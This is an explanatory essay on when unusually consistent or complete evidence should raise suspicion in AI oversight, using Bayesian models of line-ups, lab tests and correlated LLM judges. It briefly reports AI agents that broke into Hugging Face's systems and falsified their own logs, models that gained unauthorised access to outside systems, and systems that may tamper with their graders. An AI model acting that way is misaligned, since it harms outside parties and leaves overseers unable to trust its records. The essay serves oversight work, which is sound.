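# When unusually strong evidence should raise suspicion in AI oversight and incident review

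## The problem and the terms needed to reason about it

People who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually judge them from evidence that somebody else produced. An overseer is any person or body that must decide from such evidence whether an AI system is safe or behaved properly, such as a regulator or a safety team inside the company that built it. Overseers do some of this work before a system goes into use, and the rest is incident review, the investigation of what an AI system did and why after something has gone wrong. In both cases, the overseer reads test scores, logs and explanations, all of which the system under review or its developer may have influenced.

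Suppose an overseer receives the results of a hundred tests of whether a system refuses dangerous requests, and all hundred are passes. During the tests, the system could also write to the file that held its results. A hundred passes would normally be better news than ninety-five, and may still be in this case, but the overseer now has three explanations to compare.

The claim may be true, and the tests may agree because the system does refuse dangerous requests. The agreement may instead come from a shared fault, which is an innocent defect that affects every source at once, such as a grading program that returns "pass" whenever it cannot read its input. Or a person or the AI system itself may have shaped the evidence to fit the conclusion, through fabrication or selection. Fabrication is making or altering evidence to support a chosen conclusion. Selection is showing true evidence that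 favours a conclusion and leaving out the rest, as when a developer runs the test 140 times and hands over only the 100 passes.

Tampering is a practical concern. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Some of them also falsified parts of their own logs, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

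A failure state is a hidden condition, such as a shared fault or a fabrication, that makes sources agree whatever the truth is. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) give the example of a police line-up in which the suspect is so conspicuous that witness after witness picks him out, and would do so even if he were innocent. They also cite a rule of ancient Jewish law under which the high court, the Sanhedrin, acquitted a defendant whom all its judges had voted to condemn. On their reading, unanimity suggested that some evidence for the defence had not yet come to light.

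### Updating on evidence

The usual method for weighing explanations is Bayesian updating. It combines a prior probability, which is how probable the claim was before the new evidence, with a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, an introduction to probability for forensic work, explains the method with two types of box, one holding only white balls and the other holding one white ball and twelve black ones. Someone picks a box at random and draws a white ball. An all-white box gives a white ball every time and a mixed box gives one time in thirteen, so the likelihood ratio is 13. If the two types are equally common, twenty-six draws would include, on average, thirteen from each type. The all-white boxes would give thirteen white balls and the mixed boxes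 one, so the probability that this box is all-white is 13/14, or about 93%.

The prior matters as much as the ball does. If all-white boxes were thirteen times rarer than mixed ones, the same white ball would leave the two types exactly level. In general:

updated odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

If the person puts the ball back, shakes the box and draws white again, the two likelihood ratios multiply to give 13 × 13 = 169. Multiplying them is valid only because the draws are independent, which here means that, given the truth, an error in one source doesn't make an error in another more likely.

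An overseer who applied the same rule to the hundred passes would get an absurd answer. If each pass is only twice as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, a hundred passes give a combined likelihood ratio of about 10^30 in favor of safety. That ratio would outweigh any reasonable prior doubt, but no sensible person would be that sure of anything based on one results file.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes described the problem in *Multiple hypothesis testing*, a section of his textbook on probability theory. An inspector believes that a batch of parts is either one-third or one-sixth defective, and thinks one-sixth is ten times more likely. Each defective part the inspector finds doubles the odds that the batch is one-third defective. The inspector tests fifty parts and all are defective, which puts the odds at a hundred trillion to one in favor of one-third. That conclusion is implausible,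 because a batch that is one-third defective would almost never produce fifty defective parts in a row either, so the inspector must have left out an explanation.

So Jaynes adds another hypothesis, that the machine has broken down and now turns out 99% defective parts, and gives it a prior probability of one in a million. For the first few tests it makes no visible difference. The odds on the one-third batch climb to about ten to one at the seventh defective part, then start to fall. By the eleventh, the broken machine is more likely than not. Jaynes describes this as a dead hypothesis that very unexpected data can bring back to life.

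In his example, a single sound part counts against the broken-machine explanation more than two further defective parts count for it. By the same reasoning, one failure among the hundred results would count heavily against the explanation that the grader passes everything, and could raise the overseer's confidence in the test more than several extra passes would. It would be much weaker evidence against fabrication, since a forger can add a failure or two to make the results look realistic.

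### When strong evidence is suspicious

Strong evidence is suspicious only if a rival explanation predicts it better than the honest one does, however improbable the evidence is. D'Agostini shows this with two random-number generators, one of which has produced the number 0.3986964. The first had about one chance in 27 million of producing exactly that number, and the second about one in 50 million. The result slightly favours the first generator, by a ratio of 1.85, even though that generator was very unlikely to produce it.

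The same set of passes can therefore be ordinary in one test and odd in another. If a safe system passes this kind of test 999 times in 1,000, it will pass a hundred in a row about nine times out of ten. A grader stuck on "pass" will give a hundred passes every time, which is only slightly more often, so the result gives the overseer little reason to suspect the grader. But if a safe system honestly passes only about 95 times in 100, because some of the questions are ambiguous, it will pass a hundred in a row about once in 170 attempts. The result is then about 170 times more likely with a stuck grader. If the overseer is comparing only these two explanations and had put the chance of a stuck grader at one in a thousand, they should now put it at about one in seven. That is well short of proof, but it is reason enough to inspect the grader.

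The size of this effect depends on the prior. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, another section of the same textbook, Jaynes discusses a reported experiment in which a woman guessed cards 37,100 times with a one-in-five chance of being right. She was reported to have guessed 9,410 correctly, when chance alone would have given about 7,420. If telepathy and luck are the only candidates, the probability of telepathy is a decimal that begins with more than a hundred nines. The result did not persuade Jaynes of telepathy, because there were other possible explanations: errors in record-keeping, a hidden mirror, bad days left out of the report, or outright falsification. He thought each of them was more likely beforehand than telepathy, and each could produce the reported score about as easily. A more extreme score would only have made him more confident that one of them had occurred.

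Jaynes calls all these alternatives "deception", whether accidental or deliberate. That is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether to believe in telepathy. For AI evidence, it is useful to distinguish them because an overseer also has to decide what to do next. A broken grader needs repair, while a forged log needs an inquiry into who forged it.

A sceptic could use this way of thinking to dismiss anything, and Jaynes concedes part of that worry. Educated people in the eighteenth century wrongly refused to believe that stones fell from the sky. When Jaynes and a colleague reported that their method of analysing signals improved resolution by orders of magnitude, other researchers at first did not believe them. Free software that doubters could run on data of their own choosing changed their minds. It made deception a less probable explanation, which a still more impressive result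 could not have done. It is always true that someone could have faked the evidence, so this objection carries weight only if the sceptic also estimates how likely the faking was and how well it would explain what the overseer sees.

Such estimates are bound to be rough, but D'Agostini argues that only the order of magnitude matters. With a likelihood ratio of ten thousand, prior odds anywhere from 1:10 to 10:1 lead to much the same practical conclusion. He also shows why second-hand evidence is seldom that strong. He defines a "lie factor" as the probability that a witness reports something when it did not happen, divided by the probability that the witness reports it when it did. The likelihood ratio of a report can never exceed one divided by this factor. If a log is a thousand times as likely to show a refusal when one happened as when none did, the log entry can shift the odds by a factor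 of a thousand at most, however decisive the refusal itself would have been. This cap applies to honest mistakes as well as lies. The lower the cap, the more the conclusion depends on the prior, which two overseers are most likely to dispute.

### Too consistent and too complete

Evidence can look too good in two ways that people often confuse. The first is that it can be too consistent, varying less than evidence from honest sources would. Gregor Mendel's plant-breeding results are the standard example. As Gunn and colleagues note, they matched his predictions so closely that scholars have argued over their authenticity since the early twentieth century. How much variation to expect depends on what produced the evidence. An ordinary program that adds two numbers should return the same sum every time. An AI model usually picks its words with some randomness, so a hundred identically worded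 refusals would need an explanation.

Evidence is too complete when it has no gaps and answers every question before anyone asks. Investigations of real events rarely produce such evidence. In its account of the Hugging Face attack, METR admits that its timestamps are reconstructions, that the data missed a small part of the agents' communications, and that it does not know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July.

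A shared fault is a good explanation for excessive consistency but a poor one for excessive completeness, since a grader stuck on "pass" would not also supply a tidy reason for every odd entry in the log. Excessive completeness is more likely to mean that someone prepared the material. That person may be honest, because a careful engineer anticipates questions. Completeness is also expected from a machine that logs every command automatically, so a missing hour in its log would be suspicious.

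### The evidence and who can shape it

Before weighing any record, an overseer needs to know its provenance, meaning its documented origin and everyone or everything that could have changed it. Authentication is narrower. It shows that a record is what its presenter says it is, but not that its content is true. The results file in the opening example may be the file from the test machine, unaltered since the day of the test, and still contain a hundred false passes that the system wrote.

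Evaluation results are scores from tests. They depend on the people who choose the questions and the grader that marks the answers. The system under test can also affect them if it recognises the test or gains access to the grader. The grader is often another AI model, which makes it a likely source of errors shared across many scores. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relied heavily on such graders in its 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It could not check all the graders' outputs by hand and warned that some graders might be miscalibrated. It trusted comparisons between experimental conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too lenient everywhere distorts the difference between two rates less than it distorts the rates themselves.

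A transcript is the stored record of an AI system's run, including its actions, their results and often its reasoning. A tool call is an action the model takes through software, such as running a command, and a tool-call log lists these actions. The accuracy of both records depends on the software that writes them and on anyone who can alter that software or the files, which may include the model. METR found transcripts in which the command shown was not the one the agent had run. A log from the machine that received the command has a different provenance, and is a more useful check if the agent could not access it.

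The chain of thought is reasoning text that the model itself writes before it acts or answers, and the developer's training shapes how it writes this text. Anthropic cautions that models do not always put into words everything that affects their decisions. The Record, a news site, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's own research had often found such text inaccurate, while work by METR suggested that it could still be highly informative. Even with access to the reasoning, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, could not at first be certain when an agent in one of its own tests understood that it was acting in the real world.

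Reviewers can also question a model. Anthropic does this by cutting off a transcript, inserting a question and having the model continue from there. The answer is therefore new text from a rerun, and it depends partly on how the question is worded. "What's going on?" and "Are you connected to the real internet?" often got different answers. Anthropic still says it trusts these answers and the chain of thought more than its other methods, because researchers have the most practice interpreting them.

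A developer that reports on an incident decides which runs to search, what to publish and when, and it has a commercial interest in how the incident is perceived. It can also influence what outsiders report. OpenAI set the date range for METR's investigation and could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, no further redactions affected anything important to its conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covered both OpenAI's own report and what the company had still not disclosed. A developer can also be mistaken in good faith. Anthropic first told the public that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation, which had relied on what the models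 said they believed.

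## Calculating when more agreement stops adding confidence

In Jaynes's factory example, a long run of defective parts made the broken-machine explanation plausible again. Gunn and colleagues worked out how the same thing happens when witnesses or laboratory tests agree, and their formula shows roughly where more agreement stops adding confidence. Their simplest example is a clay pot.

Archaeologists dig up a Roman-era pot in Britain and want to know whether it was made there or in Italy. A laboratory can test for a trace element found in British clay, but the test is wrong 30% of the time, so a British pot tests positive with probability 0.7 and an Italian pot with probability 0.3. If the errors are independent, each positive result multiplies the odds that the pot is British by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and repeating the test should settle the question.

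Now suppose that a few manufacturers added large amounts of the element to their pots. These contaminated pots make up 1% of all finds, half of them are British, and they test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The probability of British origin now rises to about 95% after five positive results in a row and then starts to fall. It is 90% after ten and 62% after twenty, and it continues to fall towards 50%, the probability before any tests. An ordinary British pot gives ten positives in a row about 3% of the time, while a contaminated pot does so about 35% of the time. A long enough run of positives therefore points to a contaminated pot, and the test can't show where a contaminated pot was made.

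### The police line-up

The same calculation applies to the line-up with a conspicuous suspect. It needs four numbers:

- h is the probability that a witness picks out the suspect if he is guilty and the line-up is fair.
- m is the probability that a witness picks him out by mistake if he is innocent and the line-up is fair.
- q is the probability that a witness picks him out if the line-up is biased against him, whether or not he is guilty.
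- c is the probability that the line-up is biased, which is the failure state.

Gunn and colleagues took h and m from an experiment that R. A. Foster and colleagues published in 1994, in which people watched a simulated crime and then looked for the culprit in a line-up. When the culprit was present, 52% picked him, so h is 0.52. When he was absent, 80% picked somebody else. If those people chose at random among six men, an innocent suspect had a 13.3% chance of being picked, so m is 0.133. Gunn and colleagues assumed a value of 0.9 for q and tried several assumed values for c.

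If half of 20,000 suspects are guilty and one line-up in a hundred is biased, 9,900 guilty and 9,900 innocent men are in fair line-ups, and 100 of each are in biased ones. Three witnesses view each man. If their errors are independent, all three pick a guilty man in a fair line-up about 14% of the time (0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52), or 1,392 times. All three pick an innocent man in a fair line-up only 23 times. In the biased line-ups, all three pick 73 guilty men and 73 innocent ones. Of the 1,561 men whom all three witnesses pick, 1,465 are guilty, or about 94%.

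Thirteen witnesses would unanimously identify only two of the 9,900 guilty men in the fair line-ups, and none of the innocent men. In the biased line-ups, they would still unanimously identify about 25 guilty men and 25 innocent ones. Someone who knows only that thirteen witnesses agreed should therefore put the probability of guilt at about 52%.

Replacing the numbers with letters gives the general formula for n unanimous witnesses and even prior odds:

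P(guilty) = [(1 − c)h^n + c q^n] / [(1 − c)(h^n + m^n) + 2c q^n]

The numerator counts the guilty men whom everyone picked, in fair and in biased line-ups. The denominator also includes the innocent men whom everyone picked. The table applies the formula to three failure rates. Its last column gives the probability that the line-up was biased when the failure rate is 1 in 100.

| Unanimous witnesses | Guilt, if no line-up is ever biased | Guilt, if 1 in 10,000 is biased | Guilt, if 1 in 100 is biased | Bias, if 1 in 100 is biased |
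|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% | 3% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 93.8% | 9% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% | 24% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 97.7% | 58.5% | 83% |
| 13 | over 99.99% | 90.0% | 51.9% | 96% |

If 1 in 100 line-ups fails, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten who agree are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues suspect that failure rates below 1% are too optimistic for real line-ups. An official British report noted in 1976 that when line-ups go wrong, the errors tend to fall on one particular member.

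A few dissenting witnesses can greatly raise the probability of guilt. Zyga (2016) wrote in *Why too much evidence can be a bad thing*, a news report on the paper, that a single witness who picked someone else would substantially raise the probability that the rest were right. With the numbers above, the first dissenter among thirteen witnesses raises it only from 52% to 62%, because even in a biased line-up one witness in ten picks someone else. If three of the thirteen dissent, the probability is about 98%, since a biased line-up would seldom produce that many dissenters.

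### Why confidence falls, and when it does not

Written as odds, the formula shows what drives the fall. After the first few witnesses, m^n is so small that it no longer matters, and the odds of guilt are approximately:

1 + [(1 − c)/c] × (h/q)^n

For the line-up, this gives odds of 1 + 99 × 0.578^n. Each new witness multiplies the second term by 0.578, so the odds fall towards 1, an even chance. They fall because q is greater than h, meaning that witnesses identify the suspect more reliably in a biased line-up than they identify a guilty man in a fair one. If h were greater than q, the second term would grow with every witness and confidence would rise towards certainty. The failure rate c affects how soon the fall begins, but not whether the odds rise or fall.

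The effect doesn't arise when identification is easy, because h is already close to 1. Derek Abbott, one of the paper's authors, gave Zyga the example of witnesses who have to find an apple in a line-up of bananas. Nearly everyone will get it right, so an honest procedure would produce unanimity. The same is true of witnesses whom the culprit held hostage for a month, but not of people who only saw him run past.

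If the failure state makes every witness agree (q = 1), the condition for a fall in confidence is still met, but the fall is very slow. If witnesses correctly pick the apple 99% of the time and wrongly pick a banana 1% of the time, and one line-up in a hundred is rigged, confidence reaches 99% by the second witness and is still above 97% at the hundredth.

The same formula can be applied to the earlier example of a hundred passes, where a safe AI system has a 95% pass rate and one grader in a thousand is stuck on "pass". It also requires a pass rate for an unsafe system, say 80%. If safe and unsafe systems are equally common beforehand, confidence that the system is safe peaks at about 99% after 36 straight passes, then falls to 87% after a hundred and barely above 50% after two hundred. On the easier test, which a safe system passes 999 times in 1,000, confidence after a hundred passes is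 still 99.9%. The overseer therefore needs to estimate a safe system's pass rate before seeing the score.

Paradoxically, five identifications from a biased line-up indicate guilt more strongly than ten, according to Robbie Taylor, a doctoral researcher in psychology. Victoria University of Wellington describes experiments in which Taylor asked mock jurors to judge suspects from line-ups of eight people. In one biased line-up, only one person had a scar, as the culprit did. Jurors who saw a biased line-up rated the chosen suspect as less likely to be guilty than jurors who saw a fair one did, and a warning about the bias lowered their ratings.

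In the formula, ten identifications are worse than five only while the bias is possible but unconfirmed, because the extra agreement makes the bias more probable. Once the jurors know that the line-up was biased, each identification has a likelihood ratio of q/q, or 1, so they learn nothing from either five or ten. Similarly, an overseer who has already found the broken grader should discard its scores, and should not count a perfect set of them against the system.

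### Failures that still carry information

In the cases so far, confidence returns to 50% because the failure state is equally common whichever claim is true. Gunn and colleagues also consider pots whose contamination depends on their origin. If 80% of contaminated pots are British, confidence that a pot is British settles at 80% after a long run of positives, because the run shows that the pot is contaminated.

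More agreement can also push the probability of guilt below its starting point. If four out of five biased line-ups contained an innocent man, the probability would fall towards 20% as more witnesses agreed, and enough agreement would be evidence of innocence. AI tests may fail in the same way, since an unsafe system is more likely than a safe one to tamper with its own grader.

In another variant, a contaminated British pot tests positive 90% of the time and a contaminated Italian one 85% of the time. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability of British origin rises to 96% after six positives, falls to 83% after twenty-three, and then climbs again, passing 99% before the hundredth. It falls as the archaeologists discover that their test is much poorer than they thought, and climbs again because even a poor test can settle the question if they repeat it often enough.

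It can therefore be worth collecting more evidence even after confidence dips. More of the same evidence will eventually help if the faulty source's output still depends a little on the truth. The overseer needs another kind of evidence when the output doesn't depend on the truth at all, as with a grader that returns "pass" for every input.

### Repeating a test on a broken machine

Repetition can become useless even when confidence does not fall. Gunn and colleagues show this with an example from cryptography, where software often has to check that a very large number is prime, meaning it has no divisors except 1 and itself. A common method, the Rabin-Miller test, always accepts a prime. Each round wrongly accepts a composite (non-prime) number at most a quarter of the time. After k rounds, the chance of accepting a composite number is at most (1/4)^k, so after 64 rounds it is at most 2^−128,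 or about 3 in 10^39. Cryptographers often treat that as safe enough.

The calculation assumes that the computer works. A stray cosmic ray can flip a bit in its memory, and if the bit is in the wrong place, the program will accept every number it receives. Gunn and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simple program that tests for primes by trial division. Its instructions for reporting "prime" and "not prime" differ by one bit. From Google's data on memory faults, they estimate that any given bit has about one chance in 10^19 of flipping in any given second. Over a month that comes to 2.6 × 10^−13. If p is the probability that the fault has occurred, the chance of accepting a composite number is:

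(1/4)^k × (1 − p) + p

The real error rate can never be less than p, the chance that the machine is broken. After about 21 rounds, the chance that the test has been unlucky is as small as p, so the remaining 43 rounds barely reduce the error rate. The real error rate is more than 2^80 (about 10^24) times the intended one.

Here the extra rounds are wasted, but passing them never becomes evidence that the number is composite. A working test accepts a prime every time, so h is 1, and a broken machine cannot make an unbroken run of passes more likely than a prime does. The calculation also doesn't use prior odds, because an attacker may have supplied the number and would deliberately choose a composite. The useful figure is then how often such an attack would succeed.

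The remedy is to improve the machine. Gunn and colleagues calculate that a basic memory check, run every tenth of a second, would reduce the error rate after a month to 2^−108, and that stronger error-correcting memory would bring it close to the original target. Likewise, an overseer who reruns an AI evaluation a thousand times has no reason to be more confident in the result than in the grader.

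### The Sanhedrin's rule

Gunn and colleagues cite the Sanhedrin's treatment of unanimous verdicts as an early use of this reasoning. The court had 23 judges for most capital cases, and a conviction needed a majority of at least two, so at least 13 votes. As Gunn and colleagues read the rules, it also needed at least one vote for acquittal.

To model the court, they borrowed estimates of modern jury accuracy: a 75% chance of voting to convict a guilty defendant and a 14% chance of voting to convict an innocent one. They assumed that in biased proceedings each judge would vote to convict 95% of the time, a figure they call arbitrary. If one trial in a hundred is biased and half of all defendants are guilty, the probability of guilt is 59% after a 23–0 vote to convict, 79% after a 22–1 vote, and 99% after a 20–3 vote. The rule would have removed the least reliable convictions, but a court that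 wanted to be 95% sure would have needed at least three dissenters.

Whether the court had any such rule is disputed. An anonymous commenter on a blog post about the paper objected that the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and debate, attributes the statement to a single rabbi, Kahana. The commenter added that readers generally take it to mean that a court should stay open to new evidence, not that a unanimous verdict is wrong.

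An anonymous comment is weak authority on ancient law, but the passage that Gunn and colleagues quote gives it some support. In that passage, the defendant "is acquitted" because a court must put off sentencing until the next day, in the hope of finding new points for the defence. The passage does not mention biased proceedings. Zyga's claim that the lawmakers had noticed that unanimity often indicates systemic error goes further than the quoted words. The arithmetic is the same on either reading, but the rule is poor evidence that anyone in antiquity had worked it out.

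### How far to trust the curves

The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote the blog post, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*. He had read in a news report that, as more witnesses agree, the chance that they are right drops until it is no better than a guess. He replied that this "doesn't make sense" as a statement about police line-ups. He suspected that the result depended heavily on an assumption of independence, and he saw no line-up data in the paper. He found the mathematics interesting and accepted that it had some relevance to real problems, but it bothered him that people applied it so readily to particular situations.

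He is largely right about the data. The paper's values for h and m come from an experiment, but q and c do not, and the curve depends heavily on both. If a biased line-up led 60% of witnesses to pick the suspect, rather than 90%, the probability of guilt after thirteen unanimous identifications would be 94% instead of 52%. Choosing between those figures would require records of real line-ups in which investigators later established the truth, and the paper has none.

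The objection about independence is harder to assess. The model assumes that witnesses err independently of one another, both in fair line-ups and in biased ones. One commenter on Gelman's post pointed out that a single striking feature, such as blond hair, could lead every witness to the same wrong man even if the police did nothing improper. Gunn and colleagues allow for this by counting a line-up as biased if the suspect happens to look more like the culprit than the other men do, but they treat bias as all or nothing. In practice, witnesses may have discussed the crime or seen it from the same bad angle, which would make them agree more often even in a fair line-up, so their agreement would be both less informative and less suspicious than the model implies.

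The paper concedes much of this. It says that its curves for the Sanhedrin are unlikely to be exactly right, since the judges talked to one another and their error rates would have depended on the legal standards of the time. It also accepts that real bias comes in every degree. An appendix discusses a coin that could be biased by any amount, and explains that applying this approach to line-ups would give results that depend heavily on how common each degree of bias is. Without data on that, the paper keeps the two-level model. That model supports the general shape of the curve, which rises and then falls when q exceeds h, but not a rule that three witnesses are better than ten.

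Other seemingly reasonable assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion. In *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, Palonen (2016) asked how far to believe one witness who reports something rare when many others have reported only ordinary events. The model gives every report the same unknown chance of being wrong, between 0 and 20%. The estimate of that chance falls as more reports agree, because unreliable witnesses would sometimes have contradicted one another. Agreement among the ordinary reports therefore makes the rare report more credible too, and its probability of being true approaches 50% as the number of ordinary reports grows.

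Palonen and Gunn's group disagree because Gunn's group allows for a cause that makes witnesses agree regardless of the truth, and Palonen's model does not. An overseer reasons as Palonen does when they conclude that logging software is accurate because ten thousand log entries contain no contradiction. That reasoning is sound if errors can only occur independently, but if one fault could have produced all ten thousand entries, their agreement does not rule out that fault.

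### The Adolf Beck case

Court records contain cases in which many witnesses agreed and were wrong. In December 1895 Ottilie Meissonier stopped Adolf Beck in London and accused him of swindling her out of watches and rings. Other women had complained of a similar fraud by a man who posed as an aristocrat. Several of them picked Beck out of identity parades, and in March 1896 a jury convicted him. He served five years. In 1904 five more women identified him, and a court convicted him again. Ten days later the police caught the real swindler, Wilhelm Meyer, who confessed.

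Accounts differ on how many women wrongly identified Beck in the first case. Victoria University of Wellington says 22 did. A Treasury official's statement from July 1904, reprinted in Postcard History's *The Mistaken Mr. Beck* (2024), mentions one accuser and nine other women. A press report from the same year, *Adolf Beck's "Double"*, says "ten or a dozen". Smith's *The Amazing Mr Beck*, which draws on a 1924 edition of the trial, reports about 20 complaints to the police but ten complainants in court. Ten is therefore the better-supported figure, and 22 is probably the number of women who had been defrauded. The figure of ten comes from the Treasury statement and the trial, not from the official committee of inquiry, which reported in November 1904.

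With the line-up numbers used earlier, ten unanimous identifications would put the probability of guilt at only 59%, which is much closer to the truth than the jury's guilty verdict. But the witnesses were not unanimous. According to Smith, some of the women were unsure or did not pick Beck out. The police ignored those who did not pick him out, and the court heard from those who did. This selection made a mixed result look consistent.

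A full count of the witnesses' choices might not have saved Beck. Suppose ten out of twenty women had picked him and the jury had known it. About half the witnesses should pick a guilty man in a fair line-up, so the formula would have put the probability of guilt above 99.9%. The two-level model can detect a line-up so biased that nearly everyone chooses the same man, but not an innocent man who looks enough like the culprit to fool half the witnesses. By one account, Beck was the only man in the line-up with grey hair and a moustache, and the police had filled the other places with men from the street.

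Other kinds of evidence also pointed to Beck. In 1877 a court had convicted a man of nearly identical frauds, and the police officer who had arrested that man was certain that he was Beck. A handwriting expert attributed the notes from both sets of crimes to one person. He was probably right, since Meyer had committed both, but Beck was not that person. Beck could have shown that he was in South America in 1877, but the judge kept the earlier case out of the trial. The inquiry blamed the miscarriage of justice mainly on that ruling, according to The Spectator (1904).

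In 1879 a prison doctor recorded that the man convicted in 1877 was circumcised. Beck was not, so he could not have been the same man. The record was in a government file, but the Home Office did not notice the discrepancy until 1898. It then removed the earlier conviction from Beck's record but kept him in prison for the later frauds, for which it still had the testimony of ten women.

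## Checking whether agreeing sources are independent

The ten women who wrongly identified Adolf Beck could all have made that mistake without talking to each other, because his appearance gave each of them the same reason to err. Agreement is much stronger evidence when the sources don't share a reason to make the same mistake, especially if they agree on something unlikely.

Suppose a parcel is in one of a hundred lockers and a witness names locker 37. The witness is equally likely to have seen the parcel go in or to be guessing at random, so the probability that it is in locker 37 rises from 1% to just over 50%. If a second witness of the same kind also names locker 37, without having heard the first, the probability rises to 99%, because two guessers would rarely pick the same locker. The agreement also makes the witnesses more credible, raising the probability that the first one saw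 the parcel go in from 50% to 98%.

With only two lockers, the same agreement would raise the probability to just 90%. The report that was less likely beforehand ends up more credible, which *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in a book by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, calls "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. But a less likely report doesn't always end up more credible. With three lockers the figure is 89%, slightly lower than with two. Philosophers also disagree about how to describe the effect. Olsson objected to parts of L. Jonathan Cohen's earlier account of corroborating testimony. Bovens, Hartmann and two colleagues improved Olsson's model and defended Cohen, and Olsson replied that the defence failed.

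Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, write that a story that fits together deserves more confidence, other things being equal, when its sources are independent and at least partly reliable. In the locker example, if both witnesses are certainly guessing, their agreement leaves the probability at 1%. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, accepts the general result that agreement doesn't make a claim more probable unless each witness has some credibility of their own.

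Even a small risk of copying can cancel the advantage of agreement on an unlikely detail. If there is one chance in ten that the second witness simply repeated the first, the probability for locker 37 falls from 99% to 84%. With two lockers, the same risk lowers it only from 90% to 88%. When a log, a test report and an AI system's explanation all mention the same odd event, an overseer needs to know whether one of them was the source for the others.

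### What dependence costs

Copying is the extreme case. More often, sources share part of their error, and statisticians measure the overlap as a correlation, r, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Suppose an overseer averages n scores whose errors are equally large and equally correlated. The variance of that average, a measure of how much it would scatter if someone repeated the exercise, is:

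variance of one score × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If the errors were independent, r would be 0 and the variance would shrink in proportion to n. The effective number of sources is the number of independent scores whose average would be as precise:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for votes that are simply right or wrong. Twenty sources with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 20/6.7, or about three, independent sources. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so even a million would be equivalent to only about 3.3.

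| Sources | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Leslie Kish proposed the correction in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters, where members of a cluster tend to resemble one another. Test questions can form clusters too. If a hundred questions consist of ten variations on each of ten themes, and results within a theme have a correlation of 0.5, the hundred questions provide about as much information as eighteen independent questions.

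Unlike the unanimity formula, this one never counts an extra source against the claim, but only limits what that source can add. It accounts for scatter but not for constant error. If every grader marks five points too high, the average will be five points too high, even if the rest of their errors are unrelated and the effective number is large.

Majority votes have a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a model in which a hidden factor, such as a misleading question, affects all the voters at once. On some questions, this factor makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right, so adding voters makes a wrong verdict more likely. If each voter is wrong 30% of the time and the hidden factor produces a correlation of 0.3 in the scores behind the votes, adding voters cannot reduce the majority's error rate below about 17%.

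### AI models that make the same mistakes

An overseer has to estimate r to use any of these formulas, and shared mistakes are far more informative than shared correct answers. Suppose two sources each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. Both will be right 81% of the time if they work separately and 90% of the time if one copies the other, so a shared correct answer gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of copying. They would give the same wrong answer about once in 300 questions if they work separately and err at random, but once in ten if one copies the other, so a shared wrong answer gives a ratio of 30.

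In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap by checking how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. On Helm, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Errors were also correlated among 20 models that rated how well résumés suited job descriptions.

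Random choice is a low standard for judging shared mistakes, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two people who had never met would often choose the same one. But to an overseer, a shared mistake reduces the value of a second opinion by the same amount whether the models learned it from the same data or the question made it tempting.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. On Helm, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. This doesn't prove that one model derives from the other, but an overseer who had counted them as two opinions would have good reason to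 ask whether one does.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often just because they are good, so their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

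Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity between models is 0 for models that agree no more than independent ones would, and it takes account of which wrong answers they choose and how confident they are. In one experiment, nine models judged the written answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. The average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84, and the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after Goel and colleagues allowed for each model's accuracy. In one example, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model scored only 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

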